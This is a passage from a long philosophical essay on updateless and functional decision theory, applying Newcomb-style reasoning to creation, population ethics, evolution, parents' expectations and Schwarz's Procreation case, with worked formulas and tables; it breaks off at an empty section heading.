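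This analysis removes an obstacle to comparativism but doesn't show that it is true, and Greaves and Cusbert don't claim that it does. An anti-comparativist can accept that we are comparing lives and still deny that we can rank a life against the absence of one. Some people think that if Peggy has a good life, she is lucky to have been born. Others think that if she had never been born, she wouldn't have been deprived of anything, since she wouldn't have been there to lack it. A commenter on HonoreDB's essay took the second view of their own possible children, and didn't feel they were thwarting those children's preferences and rights by declining to have as many as possible.

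If comparativism is true, a grandchild whose life is good has the reason he was looking for, because the childless world is worse for him than this one. V is how good his life is. If his life is bad enough that V is negative, he instead has a reason to be someone his grandfather would not bring about.

If anti-comparativism is true, the decision-maker can't assign the childless world a value of zero for himself, because that would mean it was exactly as good for him as a life with no well-being. He also can't say that taking one box is in his interest. He could still assign a number because he prefers worlds with him in them, or because he thinks such worlds are better overall. The procedure works equally well with those numbers, but its defenders could no longer tell a two-boxer that she is losing out by her own standards unless she shares the preference.

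An intermediate position is what Greaves and Cusbert call *variantism*. On its comparativist version, if the grandchild exists, existing is better for him than never existing, but if he had never existed, that would not have been worse for him. They see no terrible flaw in this view but little reason to hold it. It would suit a grandchild reasoning after his birth, but it would be awkward for a calculation made before creation, because the ranking of the two worlds would depend on which one is actual.

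### Adding up over several instances

An agent who knows what one life is worth must still decide how to combine the value of several lives. In Nesov's numbered rooms, an agent who maximizes the total writes 4 and one who maximizes the average per occupant writes 6, although both follow the updateless procedure.

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, has the same disagreement. In another chapter of Roussos and Bowman's collection, Dean Spears and Orri Stefánsson describe the standard objections to each side. Ranking worlds by total well-being leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very well-off people, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Ranking by average well-being avoids this but has the odd result that if the only person alive is very happy, adding a second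 who is nearly as happy makes the world worse.

Philosophers have also proposed *variable-value* views, on which each additional person contributes less as the population grows. Suppose an agent counts the first occupant of Nesov's rooms fully, the second at half and the third at a quarter. Writing 4 fills three rooms and is worth $4 × 1.75 = $7. Writing 5 fills two and is worth $5 × 1.5 = $7.50, and writing 6 fills one and is worth $6. This agent writes 5, which neither of the others would. Spears and Stefánsson argue that such views don't escape the original problem, because on plausible assumptions about the size and prosperity of the future, they still rank many particular populations with lives barely worth living above particular populations that are very well off.

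In the Prometheus discussion, one commenter wrote that total utilitarians should take one box and average utilitarians should take both. The second half of this depends on who else is alive. If there are N other people with an average well-being of A, adding someone with well-being *u* changes the average by

(*u* − A) / (N + 1)

An average utilitarian can therefore use the earlier calculation if she measures V from the average, A, instead of from zero. When Prometheus is 99 percent accurate, she takes one box unless her life without the money is worth at least $98.98 less than the average. If everyone else has an equally good life and $100 from Omega, her life without the money is worth $100 less than the average, so she takes both boxes, as the commenter said.

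### The highest price

HonoreDB's Prometheus asks for only $100. A greedier creator might make people only if he predicts that they will pay some larger cost, *c*, which could be money, pain or years of work. Let p again be the chance that he is right about any given blueprint. If he creates someone who pays, she ends up with V − *c*. If he creates someone who refuses, she keeps all of V, since he can do nothing to her afterward. Before creation, it is better to be someone who pays when

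p(V − *c*) > (1 − p)V

Collecting the terms in V gives (2p − 1)V > p*c*. If the creator does better than chance, we can divide by 2p − 1:

V > p*c* / (2p − 1)

At p = 0.99, existing has to be worth about 1.01 times the cost, *c*. Solving for *c* gives the most the creator could demand, V × (2 − 1/p).

| Creator's accuracy (p) | Highest price, as a share of V |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | 33.3% |
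| 0.75 | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 88.9% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% |
| 0.9999 | 99.99% |

A reliable creator could therefore demand nearly everything that makes existing worthwhile. If V is $1 million and he is 99 percent accurate, an updateless agent would pay up to about $989,900 and keep about $10,100. Given 1,000 blueprints for people who would pay and 1,000 for people who would refuse, he would create 990 payers with $10,100 each and 10 refusers with $1 million each, so each group would have about $10 million in total. If the price were slightly lower, the agent would prefer creating the 990 payers, even though each would have far less than a refuser. Readers who object to the Repugnant Conclusion may also object to this preference.

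If the creator creates a fraction *a* of the payers and a fraction *b* of the refusers, the highest price he can charge is V × (1 − *b*/*a*). He can therefore miss most of the payers and still charge nearly V, as long as he creates a much smaller fraction of the refusers. For example, he could charge 99 percent of V if he used one in 50 of the payers' blueprints and one in 5,000 of the refusers' blueprints.

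The same formula covers cases where refusing brings a reward, if we add the reward to V and count its loss as part of the cost. In Aris Katsaris's variant, Prometheus wants people who will choose self-mutilation over a million dollars, so *c* includes both the injury and the forgone million. At his figure of 99.99 percent accuracy, the calculation favors mutilation as long as the life that remains is worth more than about one ten-thousandth of an uninjured life with the money.

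Katsaris would take the million, reasoning that he already knows which kind of person he is. The natural reply is that he can't use this knowledge to decide, since he has it only because of what he has decided. If he came to think that he should choose mutilation, he would be just as confident of being the other kind of person.

His other reason is that he is concerned about himself. He is more explicit elsewhere in the thread, where he denies sharing any identity with the people who would do as Prometheus wants. This reason is harder to answer, because if he cares how his life goes but not whether he might never have had one, he would give up nothing in order to exist, however accurate the forecast.

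People who do value existing can agree with him about some demands. One commenter thought that if a creator's demands are horrible enough, it is better not to exist than to obey, and the formula gives the same result whenever *c* exceeds V. HonoreDB advises weighing a lower chance of having existed against everything else one values, and giving in completely only if never having existed would be infinitely bad. The disagreement is about mutilations that would leave a life still worth living. An updateless agent who wants to exist would submit to such a mutilation to satisfy a reliable creator, and many people will take that as evidence against updatelessness, against placing much value on having existed, or both. HonoreDB saw a possible use for the argument, calling it a "truly marvelous hack" for creating an AI that wants to fulfill its creators' intentions.

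### Extortion or trade

An extortionist threatens to leave his victim worse off than if he had never approached her, as the researcher with the computer virus did in Soares and Fallenstein's example. A creator's demand for 99 percent of what makes life worthwhile sounds similar, but a creator who predicts a refusal puts the blueprint back in the file, which leaves nobody worse off than if he had never opened the file. If comparativism is true, everyone who gives up less than V is better off than if they had never existed.

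This makes the arrangement look more like *acausal trade*, which the EA Forum's *Acausal trade* page describes as a speculative form of cooperation between agents who can't affect or communicate with each other. Each predicts what the other wants and does it. HonoreDB describes the essay's second example, about evolution, as a mutually beneficial trade of this kind. The creator's benefit is less clear in the mutilation case, since Katsaris doesn't say why anyone would want people to injure themselves.

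Whether refusing is a good policy depends on what the creator would do if nobody were willing to meet the demand. One commenter argued that refusing the demands of "evil parents" is collectively rational because it deters them, even if it isn't rational for each individual. The commenter added that the right response to Prometheus is probably to have Omega help find and punish him.

We can work out when this deterrence would succeed. Suppose every blueprint would grow into someone who refuses, and there is a probability *r* that the creator gives up his demand and makes people anyway. Refusing is then worth *r*V to each of them. If he is almost perfectly accurate, paying is worth about V − *c*. Refusing together is better when

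*r* > 1 − *c*/V

If the creator demands 90 percent of what existing is worth, refusing is better if the chance that he is bluffing is above 10 percent. If he demands $100 from people whose lives are worth $1 million to them, refusing is better only if that chance is above 99.99 percent. Collective refusal therefore makes most sense when the demand is a large share of what existing is worth.

If Prometheus really would rather create nobody, those who would refuse him gain nothing by it, because he never creates them. This is an important difference from the virus case, where the researcher doesn't release the virus if every possible victim would refuse to pay, so they all keep their money.

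Deterrence also requires many people to refuse, and one person's refusal doesn't cause anybody else's. An agent can count the others' refusals only if their choices depend on the same algorithm as hers. Another commenter asked whether Prometheus learns from his mistakes. If he does, each two-boxer he creates by accident makes him better at rejecting similar blueprints in the future. Even a follower of CDT would count this as an effect of taking both boxes, but it would matter only to someone who cares whether future two-boxers exist, and the commenter didn't particularly care.

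### A bargain with someone who might have existed

Prometheus created the people who are deciding whether to satisfy him, but the Creating Bob the Jerk problem, a LessWrong puzzle from 2012, removes that connection. You already exist, and Omega has given you a machine that can create Bob, who would make your life worse. If Bob had existed instead of you and had received such a machine, he would have created you if and only if you would create him. The puzzle is whether you should switch on the machine.

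One commenter worked out a condition for doing so. Let Y be how good each day of your life is without Bob, and X the amount by which he makes each day worse. Assume that there are equally many worlds where you exist and could create Bob and worlds where he exists and could create you. If your policy is to create him, you exist in both kinds of world and have Y − X in each. If it is to refuse, you have Y in your own worlds and nothing in Bob's, for an average of Y/2. Creating him is at least as good when

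Y − X ≥ Y/2, or Y ≥ 2X

You should create Bob if he would take away no more than half the value of your days. If a day without him is worth $100 to you and he takes away $30, creating him gives you $70 in every world, while refusing gives you an average of $50.

This answer depends heavily on the assumption of equally many worlds. Another commenter pointed out that if you live in a thousand universes and Bob lives in one, creating him makes you worse off in a thousand universes in exchange for a life in one more. The average for refusing is then 1,000/1,001 of Y, so Y must be at least 1,001 times X. Bob could take at most about 10 cents from your $100 day.

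There is some reason to think the numbers are this lopsided. Bob is someone who would analyze your decisions and create *you* in particular, so a full description of him has to contain a description of you, along with everything else about him. If simpler things have higher prior probabilities, as is commonly assumed, he is much less likely to exist than you are. The commenter guessed that his probability is so small that you should ignore him.

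The person who proposed the condition wasn't convinced. If a description of Bob has to include you, a full description of you might also have to include Bob, since you know about him and are deciding whether to create him. The two descriptions could then be about equally complex. If we describe Bob only loosely, many possible beings fit the description, and together they may be quite probable. But it isn't clear that you should strike a bargain with all of them.

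Another objection was that Bob can't exist in a world without you, because being created by you is part of who he is. The reply was that under UDT, you consider every world that a program could generate. If your brain can model Bob well enough to think about his offer, some of those worlds should contain a more complete version of him that you didn't create.

We can avoid these difficulties by stipulating that Bob had an equal chance of being created. In one commenter's version, Prometheus draws up complete plans for both you and Bob and tosses a coin to decide which to use. The coin lands heads, so he creates you and lets you choose whether to create Bob as well. But the same commenter noticed that the coin toss makes Bob unnecessary. Prometheus could ask you for $100 and tell you that, if the coin had landed tails, he would have created you only if he predicted that you would pay after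 heads.

This is counterfactual mugging with existence as the prize. If you would pay *c*, you have V − *c* after heads and V after tails, and if you would refuse, you have V after heads and nothing after tails. Paying is better whenever V is greater than *c*. Bob can make you worse off by only half of Y, because you would have to put up with him whether the coin landed heads or tails.

The commenter could think of no reason, apart from a sense of obligation, to treat the two problems differently. But people who pay in the original might still refuse here. *Counterfactual Mugging*, the post that introduced the original case, asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning. In that case, the benefit goes to someone who exists however the coin lands. One participant in the Prometheus discussion said they could commit to honoring every favorable bet, even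 one made without their consent, but saw no point in committing to honor their own non-existence, because no other version of them would be there to keep the other side of the agreement.

The last objection to Bob is that we can imagine other beings with opposing demands. The commenter who thought Bob too improbable to matter also imagined an Anti-Bob, who will create you if you *don't* create Bob, or will create you and torture you forever if you do. If we take one seriously, we should take the other seriously too. The commenter conceded that Anti-Bob is even less likely than Bob, and the person defending the bargain added that Bob would have to worry about an anti-you in the same way.

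Anti-Bob would create you whether or not you create Bob, so in his worlds, creating Bob only gets you tortured. Creating Bob does gain you a life in the worlds where Bob exists instead of you. But if Anti-Bob is exactly as likely as Bob, endless torture in Anti-Bob's worlds would outweigh an ordinary life in Bob's. Creating Bob makes sense only if he is so much more likely than Anti-Bob that the extra life makes up for both the risk of torture and the harm Bob does in the worlds where you exist anyway. In the Prometheus case, Omega tells you who created you and what he was looking for. Nobody tells you anything like that about Bob, so you would have to rely on your own prior for how likely he and Anti-Bob are.

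## Do parents and evolution put real people in this position?

Unlike Bob, evolution certainly exists, and most people know roughly how it produced them. In the second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB argues that this puts real people in the same position as the ones Prometheus made. HonoreDB calls natural selection Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and says it "created" you because your kind reproduces. HonoreDB concludes that if you would take one box from Omega in order to have been created, you should also try to have many descendants.

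HonoreDB's argument begins with two everyday explanations. A knife has a handle so that people can hold it without cutting themselves, and people have eyebrows to keep sweat out of their eyes. Both explain why a thing exists by what it does later, and both are shorthand for a longer story about a process that tends to produce useful designs. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem similarly say the million is there because they won't take box A. HonoreDB then answers the question "Why do I exist?" with "Because you're going to have lots of children."

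HonoreDB finds the conclusion repugnant because the act that leaves the most descendants may sometimes be rape or murder. He ends the essay by asking readers to refute the conclusion.

### What the creator's choice depended on

Many readers answered that evolution doesn't forecast anything. One pointed out that in evolution, only those who reproduce leave descendants. Evolution contains no model of you, so you can't infer what it did from what you will decide. Another noted that evolution can't respond to your childlessness until you have died childless. In many species most individuals never reproduce, and the species survives because the few that do leave many offspring.

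HonoreDB anticipated the related complaint that nobody can trade with something without a mind. Suppose Omega says that a physical law determines whether there is money in the box. HonoreDB thinks the law's inability to negotiate would be a foolish reason to leave the money behind. This seems right, but the law must still give different results for people who would choose differently.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent's choice also affects programs that match its own on only some inputs. Such a program doesn't have to be a forecast or belong to anything that thinks.

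We can ask whether a creator would have acted differently if the agent's algorithm had returned a different answer and everything else had stayed the same. The most he can get an updateless agent to give up is still V × (1 − *b*/*a*), where *a* is the fraction he creates of those who would agree and *b* is the fraction he creates of those who would refuse. If her answer makes no difference to whether he creates her, *a* equals *b* and she should give up nothing.

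Prometheus passes this test if he works out how each person would reason about the boxes. Natural selection acted on what your ancestors did, and you decide whether to have children only afterward. Your decision could make a difference to your existence only if your ancestors' decisions came from the same algorithm as yours.

### The smoking lesion

Genes might still connect the decision to have children with having been born. People with genes that make them want children tend to have ancestors who wanted them too. Deciding to have a large family is therefore some evidence that you carry such genes. One commenter argued that this makes the evolution case equivalent to the *smoking lesion* problem, not to Newcomb's problem.

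In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and people with the lesion are equally likely to get cancer whether or not they smoke. Under CDT, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. On a simple reading of EDT, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Many philosophers regard this as a serious objection to EDT.

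A follower of FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The predictor computes what her algorithm will return, whereas the lesion causes cancer without computing anything. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that an earlier theory of his also recommends taking one box and gives the causal answer in Solomon's Problem, another case in which a gene produces a misleading correlation. The commenter concluded that any theory that gives both answers can also handle the Azathoth problem.

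An invented example shows how a gene could mislead someone about evolution. Of 1,000 possible people, half would carry a gene for wanting children. Because of the gene's effect on their ancestors, 80 percent of carriers are born but only 20 percent of non-carriers. Ninety percent of carriers would choose a large family, compared with 10 percent of non-carriers.

| | Would choose a large family | Would not |
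|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 360 of 450 born (80%) | 40 of 50 born (80%) |
| Non-carriers | 10 of 50 born (20%) | 90 of 450 born (20%) |
| Everyone | 370 of 500 born (74%) | 130 of 500 born (26%) |

A carrier who decides against children was just as likely to be born as one who decides in favor, and the same is true of non-carriers, so the decision only indicates which gene a person has. Yet putting the bottom row into the formula makes it seem worth giving up as much as 65 percent of the value of existing to be someone who chooses a large family.

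Even a follower of EDT wouldn't have children for this reason. Abstaining would be good news for the smoker because she doesn't yet know whether she has the lesion. People deciding whether to have children already know they were born, so having them wouldn't be news about that. The argument would appeal only to someone who sets that knowledge aside and treats every correlation as a form of control.

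Another commenter thought the evolution case was closer to Newcomb's problem than to a case where a lesion causes an urge. They argued that once you have noticed the urge, you learn nothing more about your genes from your decision, whereas in the evolution case, your final decision determines whether your genes get passed on. The first commenter replied that your decision determines whether your genes are passed on after you, but your existence depends on whether they were passed on before you.

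A better version of HonoreDB's argument concerns genes that shape the decision itself. Suppose gene G makes people decide against children. Your ancestors who had G would have decided against them too, and you would not exist. This version doesn't require anyone to predict your decision, because your ancestors ran the same algorithm you do. One reader objected that anyone with G exists, and so must have ancestors who reproduced. That is possible if G only makes childlessness more likely, but then G is one of many influences on the decision, like the lesion.

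The argument would work for a creature whose genes contained a complete rule for when to lay eggs. If the rule were "never," the line would have ended with its first member. Human genes don't specify reproductive decisions so completely. One commenter suggested that they affect the desire for sex and status but not the use of condoms, and recommended following the desire while using a condom. Another thought that anyone who adopts a decision theory and overrides her instincts has removed the influence of her genes, unless they also predisposed her to adopt that theory.

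This objection may also apply to Prometheus, since he only sees blueprints for embryos. As one commenter noted, if he relies on "hard-wired" factors such as genes, the reasoning that favors smoking also favors taking both boxes. He gives people a reason to take one box only if he works out from the blueprint how they would think.

### A predictor who copies the last player

HonoreDB wasn't convinced that replacing Prometheus with evolution should change the answer. Suppose Omega makes no predictions. He picks the past player who most reminds him of you and puts the million in box B only if that player took one box. If your choice matches that player's 95 percent of the time, taking one box is worth $950,000 on average and taking both is worth $51,000, the same as with a predictor who is right 95 percent of the time.

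This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only forecasts count. But to a follower of FDT, it matters why the choices match, even if the average payoffs are the same. If the earlier player thought about the boxes as you do, the same algorithm produced both choices, and you have a reason to take one box. If Omega matched you by hair color, and people with red hair happen to prefer one box, the match is like the lesion and gives you no such reason.

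HonoreDB also imagined an evolutionary process trained on copies of every human mind in chronological order, which acts like a predictor without knowing that it is one. Such a process might respond to how you think, but real natural selection never acted on your mind before you were born. As one commenter put it, evolution acted on only some of the parts that make you up, and in completely different combinations.

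Your parents also differ from Omega's past players in that they certainly had a child, whereas a past player might have taken both boxes. If knowing this justified ignoring the link, seeing the million would justify taking both transparent boxes, which followers of UDT won't accept.

One commenter avoided this difficulty by changing the example. God offers everyone in the world two transparent boxes, once each. He predicts that each person will take only box B, so he always puts $1,000,000 in it. Box A contains a white elephant, which you value at $1,000. Hardly anybody else wants it, so God's predictions are almost always right. You should still take both boxes, because he would have filled box B whatever you were going to do.

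The elephant represents the life you could have without children. Most people want children anyway, which is why the pattern has held for so long, but their reasons don't apply to someone who would rather not have them. Taking the elephant is justified because God makes the same prediction about everyone. After some discussion, the commenter agreed that knowing the prediction isn't what justifies it, since you can also see the million in the ordinary transparent problem.

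The comparison isn't exact, because your parents could have stayed childless, whereas God fills every box. But as long as their choice didn't depend on how you would reason, *a* still equals *b*, and you can take the elephant.

### Ancestors who never heard the argument

Your ancestors might have had children without ever asking whether they owed it to natural selection. One commenter said that Azathoth, a nickname for evolution, wasn't smart enough to have invented this sort of trade. The commenter compared it to thinking of a product, trying to buy it, and finding that nobody sells it because you were the first to think of it.

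HonoreDB answers objections like this by describing the shared reasoning more abstractly. Your ancestors could also have reasoned their way out of having children, and ideas opposed to reproduction have existed throughout history. Perhaps you and your great-grandmother both follow the rule "have children if you want them and can support them."

But if she wanted children and you don't, the same rule can give the two of you different answers. A policy can assign one action to her circumstances and another to yours, and you exist because of what it assigned to hers. An updateless agent in your position can therefore favor having children in her circumstances and still decide the matter on its merits in yours. Having heard HonoreDB's argument is also a difference in circumstances. A policy of having children unless one has read *You're in Newcomb's Box* would have produced the same ancestors.

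This answer fails if your circumstances are indistinguishable from your ancestors', and one commenter described a planet where they would be. Conditions there stay almost the same for unimaginably many generations. Every few generations the environment resets and only durable spores survive, so nobody can leave a message or build up technology. Everyone therefore faces the same decision with the same information as their ancestors. The commenter would take HonoreDB's argument very seriously there, but not in a world where people grow up in conditions completely different from their ancestors'.

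It is also unclear what the Azathoth argument would require of people whose conditions have changed. One reader asked whether to do what helped their ancestors have many children or what would produce the most children now. HonoreDB described the first as obeying one's base desires and the second as engineering a retrovirus to turn the next generation into one's clones, and worried that the answer could be both. Many things contributed to anyone's existence, and the argument seems to give us obligations to all of them. The test we have been using removes most of these obligations, because it counts only the contributions that depended on our own decision algorithm.

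Another reader wondered whether the trade might begin to work in the distant future if enough people came to believe in it, and thought not, because nobody has a reason to start. The argument applies only after a large share of humanity has reasoned this way for so long that people who reason differently have mostly not been born. But if many generations adopted this reasoning by mistake, their descendants might have a good reason to continue.

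### What parents expected

Parents do make forecasts, and HonoreDB later thought they might have been a better example than Azathoth. Some parents must have been justifiably confident that their child would turn out a certain way, and would not have had the child otherwise. Aris Katsaris imagined a mother who had you because she was 99.9 percent certain that you would support the Boston Celtics, and parents who were equally certain that you would become an Islamist jihadi. Katsaris said that obeying them because you value your existence would be insane, and that the argument invents a debt to one's ancestors.

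A forecast can be this reliable without depending on how the child would reason. Suppose 999 in 1,000 children raised in devoted Celtics households become fans, and your mother knows this. She would have been just as confident if you were going to be the one exception. Carlsmith similarly argues that what matters with any predictor is whether the prediction was sensitive to your choice, since a prediction made by tossing a coin can also be correct.

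Unlike Prometheus, parents also usually have no blueprint to examine when they decide to try for a child, so they can't respond to anything that distinguishes the child they will have from the others they might have had. At most, they can consider how *any* child of theirs would be likely to think.

Imagine a couple who want a child mainly so that someone will take over their farm. They try to predict what the child would do on learning this, by thinking the problem through as the child would. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance they will have a child if they conclude that the child would stay, and a 60 percent chance if they conclude that the child would leave. If their conclusion is always right, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6, so an updateless child who wants to exist should be willing to give up as much as a third of what existing is worth to stay on the farm.

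Real parents are less perceptive. If the couple reach the right conclusion 60 percent of the time, they have 78 percent of the children who would stay and 72 percent of those who would leave. The most they could ask for then falls to about 8 percent of V. It is zero if they do no better than chance, or if they would have had a child regardless of what they concluded.

A parent's expectation gives the child this kind of reason only if the parents might have decided not to have a child and based their decision on how the child would reason. Both conditions come in degrees, and even a small dependence could justify a small sacrifice, such as going to a few basketball games, but not becoming a jihadi. In a case that Schwarz uses against FDT, the father has already faced his son's choice and reasoned about it in the same way, so he doesn't need to forecast anything.

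thiagovscoelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, argues that real people never face Newcomb's problem at all, and quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's judgment that it "simply cannot occur." The farming couple suggest a more modest conclusion. Their situation isn't impossible, but few parents are likely to think in this way or to be good at it. One commenter on HonoreDB's essay similarly guessed that the logical correlations between ordinary people are low, so that UDT would usually give standard advice about voting, giving to charity and having children. The commenter admitted to not knowing how to calculate them.

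### Which algorithm are you?

Whether the couple really modelled their child's reasoning depends on which of the child's thoughts count. Nesov asks this more generally: if you are the algorithm, which algorithm are you, and what runs it? A person carries out many computations at once. One might be a simple comparison of two sums of money, which countless people have made, while another might include everything she remembers and feels that afternoon, which nobody else will ever repeat.

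Soares uses a stag hunt to illustrate his distinction between a person and her decision algorithm. In this game, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Two players who recognize the game will do the same short calculation and make the same choice. Soares says that this shared calculation controls what both hunters do, while neither hunter controls the other. If each player were instead asked to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures matched, they would probably draw different things, because drawing depends on their separate memories and tastes.

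He adds that a person who is still wavering over Newcomb's problem uses much more of her personality to decide than someone who has settled on a theory. Her decision procedure is therefore closer to being unique to her. Most people who think hard about having children are probably like her. They consider their partner, their health, their savings and their own childhood, and a great-grandparent is unlikely to have used anything close to the same procedure.

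Soares also holds that an algorithm can't control anything that happened before its earliest instance. If your decision to have children rests on HonoreDB's argument, the earliest instance of that reasoning occurred when somebody first thought of the argument or predicted how a person would respond to it. A simpler procedure that you share with your ancestors might be much older, but it would have to be what settles your decision. Otherwise, we could learn nothing about their decisions from yours.

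### How knowledge ends control

One commenter on HonoreDB's essay argued that this kind of control lasts only while we are uncertain. If you knew only that people who decide as you do tend to have a certain evolutionary past, your decision would give you weak control over that past. As you learned more about how evolution works, you would have less control, or discover that you never had any. The commenter compared this to voting. You control how other people vote only to the extent that your decision changes what you expect of them, given everything else you know. You already know a lot about other voters, so the effect may be small.

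This doesn't rule out leaving the $1,000 in the grandfather case, even though the grandchild already knows that he was born. The commenter's claim also covers knowing the *probability* of the thing you hope to control, and how likely the grandchild was to be born still depends on what his algorithm returns. If he learned that his grandfather had ignored the forecast and tossed a coin, he would know that the probability was one half whatever he did with the boxes, so he would no longer have any control over it. What we know about natural selection is more like learning about the coin.

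This need for uncertainty has a formal counterpart in the "chicken rule," which a reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* describes. Under this rule, an agent immediately performs any action that it proves it won't perform. If its reasoning is sound, it can then never prove that one of its actions is impossible, so it can still compare them. The rule only stops the agent from knowing its own choice too early, so the agent may still find out what a predictor has done.

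That is the difficulty in the *agent simulates predictor* problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. She can't run the agent's program, but she can reason briefly about it. The agent can simulate her completely and learn what she put in box B before it chooses.

Suppose the agent does this. It now treats the contents of box B as settled, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever they are, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without repeating the agent's calculations, because she only needs to notice that the agent will find out her prediction and then take both boxes. She therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler program that takes one box without investigating gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily verify what it will do.

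Nesov has this problem in mind when he warns that thinking too much can cut an algorithm off from some of its instances. The powerful agent would do better to choose before running the simulation, and its program would have to make this obvious to the predictor. Nesov notes that an earlier algorithm can decide which later algorithm an instance runs. The predictor might therefore still be able to predict a short procedure for deciding whether to investigate further, even if it can't predict the investigation itself.

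The farmers' child could make the same mistake. She might spend years studying decision theory and her parents' psychology, and conclude that their forecast couldn't have depended on reasoning as elaborate as hers. Her parents couldn't have followed that reasoning, but they wouldn't have needed to if they could foresee that a child of theirs would keep studying the question until she found a reason to leave.

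## Should you have children because your father reasoned as you do?

The farmers' child could at least doubt that her parents had followed her reasoning. In Procreation, a case Schwarz presents in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the parent doesn't have to understand his child at all. A son is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

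The father only had to think about his own problem. If he and his son both follow FDT, they reason the same way about whether to have children. Had FDT recommended staying childless, the father would probably have done so, and the son would probably never have been born. A son who follows FDT therefore has children and is miserable. A son who follows CDT stays childless, because his father's choice is in the past and having children would only make him miserable. A son who follows EDT also stays childless, because he has already taken his own birth into account. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

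### How likely the father's agreement has to be

Let r now be the chance that the father ran the son's decision algorithm on the same problem, and let b be the chance that he would have had a son if he didn't run it. The son assigns both prior probabilities before using his own birth as evidence. V is how much better a childless life is for the son than never existing, and c is how much worse his life would be with children than without them.

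If the algorithm returns "have children," the son is born with probability r + (1 − r)b and has a life worth V − c. If it returns "stay childless," a father who ran it had no son. The son is then born only if his father did something else and happened to have a child, which has probability (1 − r)b, and his life is worth V. Having children is better when

(r + (1 − r)b)(V − c) > (1 − r)bV

The term (1 − r)bV appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what is left by r gives

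V > c(1 + b(1 − r)/r)

The table uses V = 100, c = 60 and b = 0.5.

| Chance that the father ran the same algorithm (r) | Have children | Stay childless | Children are better when V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 × 40 = 38 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 63.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 × 40 = 30 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 × 40 = 22 | 0.45 × 100 = 45 | 330 |

With these values, FDT recommends having children only if r is above about 43 percent. Schwarz says that if FDT recommended staying childless, there would be "a significant probability that I wouldn't exist," but that isn't quite enough to support his conclusion. At r = 0.1, a son whose algorithm returns "stay childless" has a 55 percent chance of never being born, compared with 45 percent if it returns "have children." That 10-point difference is too small to justify a miserable life.

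Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar threshold for a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. If she wrongly expects payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, and a follower of FDT refuses. Once her error rate passes 1 in 1,000, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average and the follower pays. A commenter called James made this point to Schwarz, who had written as though followers of FDT would never pay. Schwarz agreed that whether they pay depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but noted that they would still refuse to pay even $1 to a very reliable one.

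### Does FDT let the son take his birth for granted?

If the son treats his birth as certain whatever his algorithm returns, he gets 40 by having children and 100 by staying childless, and r no longer matters. Schwarz's argument works only if FDT rules out treating his birth as certain in this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT doesn't let an agent use her own existence to rule out possibilities. In their equation for CDT, the agent supposes that she performs an act and averages over only the possibilities that fit what she has observed. In the equation for FDT, she supposes that her algorithm returns a certain output *when it receives that observation*. The observation determines which output she varies, but she doesn't discard the possibilities that conflict with it. If she observes that she has been born, she still counts the cases in which she wasn't.

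One formula in their paper seems to conflict with this. When they apply FDT to the transparent boxes, the formula also conditions on the agent seeing a full box. Taken literally, this would exclude every case in which box B is empty, and taking both boxes would come out $1,000 ahead. But the calculation that follows includes the 1 percent of cases in which a one-boxer finds box B empty, so the extra condition appears to be a slip.

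The son could also object, though it doesn't help him, that he doesn't observe his birth during the problem. He has known about it all his life, so it belongs among the beliefs he starts with. Take r = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and suppose he expects FDT to recommend children. Of 100 possible fathers, the 50 who follow FDT all have sons, and so do 25 of the others. Since he knows he was born, he assigns a probability of 2/3 to his father having followed FDT.

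He now supposes that FDT recommends staying childless. If his father followed FDT, he has to suppose that his father stayed childless too, because that choice depends on the same output. He then has a 1/3 chance of a life worth 100, for an expected value of about 33, whereas having children gives him 40 for certain. These are the 25 and 30 from the table, each divided by 0.75, so having children is still better. Staying childless would be better only if he held his birth fixed *after* supposing a different output, and FDT doesn't allow that.

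However, if the son starts out certain that FDT recommends staying childless, he can infer from his birth that his father didn't follow FDT, and he then has no reason to have children. Whichever recommendation he expects from FDT, his reasoning would therefore confirm it. Calculating from prior probabilities avoids this circularity because he can begin without an expectation about his own choice.

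The equation also limits which fathers' choices depend on their sons'. A follower of FDT varies the output of her decision procedure for her own beliefs and observations, and no father has exactly the same beliefs as his son. The father's choice changes with the son's only if the son's diagram of dependencies connects them, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no general method for drawing that diagram. Schwarz can stipulate that the choices were the same, but a real son would have to estimate r, which would usually be small because his reasoning differs from his father's.

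### The first father

In 2019 a commenter on Schwarz's essay asked why the father had a child, since it made him miserable too. Presumably he reasoned that he wouldn't have existed unless the grandfather had made the same choice, and the grandfather reasoned the same way about his own father. But the line must have started with someone whose existence didn't depend on any such choice. That man would have stayed childless, so none of the others would have been born. The commenter concluded that no follower of FDT could face this problem. In a related objection, James argued in 2022 that the father had no reason to choose misery unless his own birth depended on the choice in the same way.

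Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to *believe* that his father faced the same choice, and that none of the cases in his essay involves certainty. This reply works, but the father's choice was the same only if he also believed that his own father probably faced it. The first man to believe this was wrong, though he could have had good evidence for it. His mistake would be enough to start the line, because he would have had a child for the same reason as everyone after him.

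### Heighn's charge that the case is unfair

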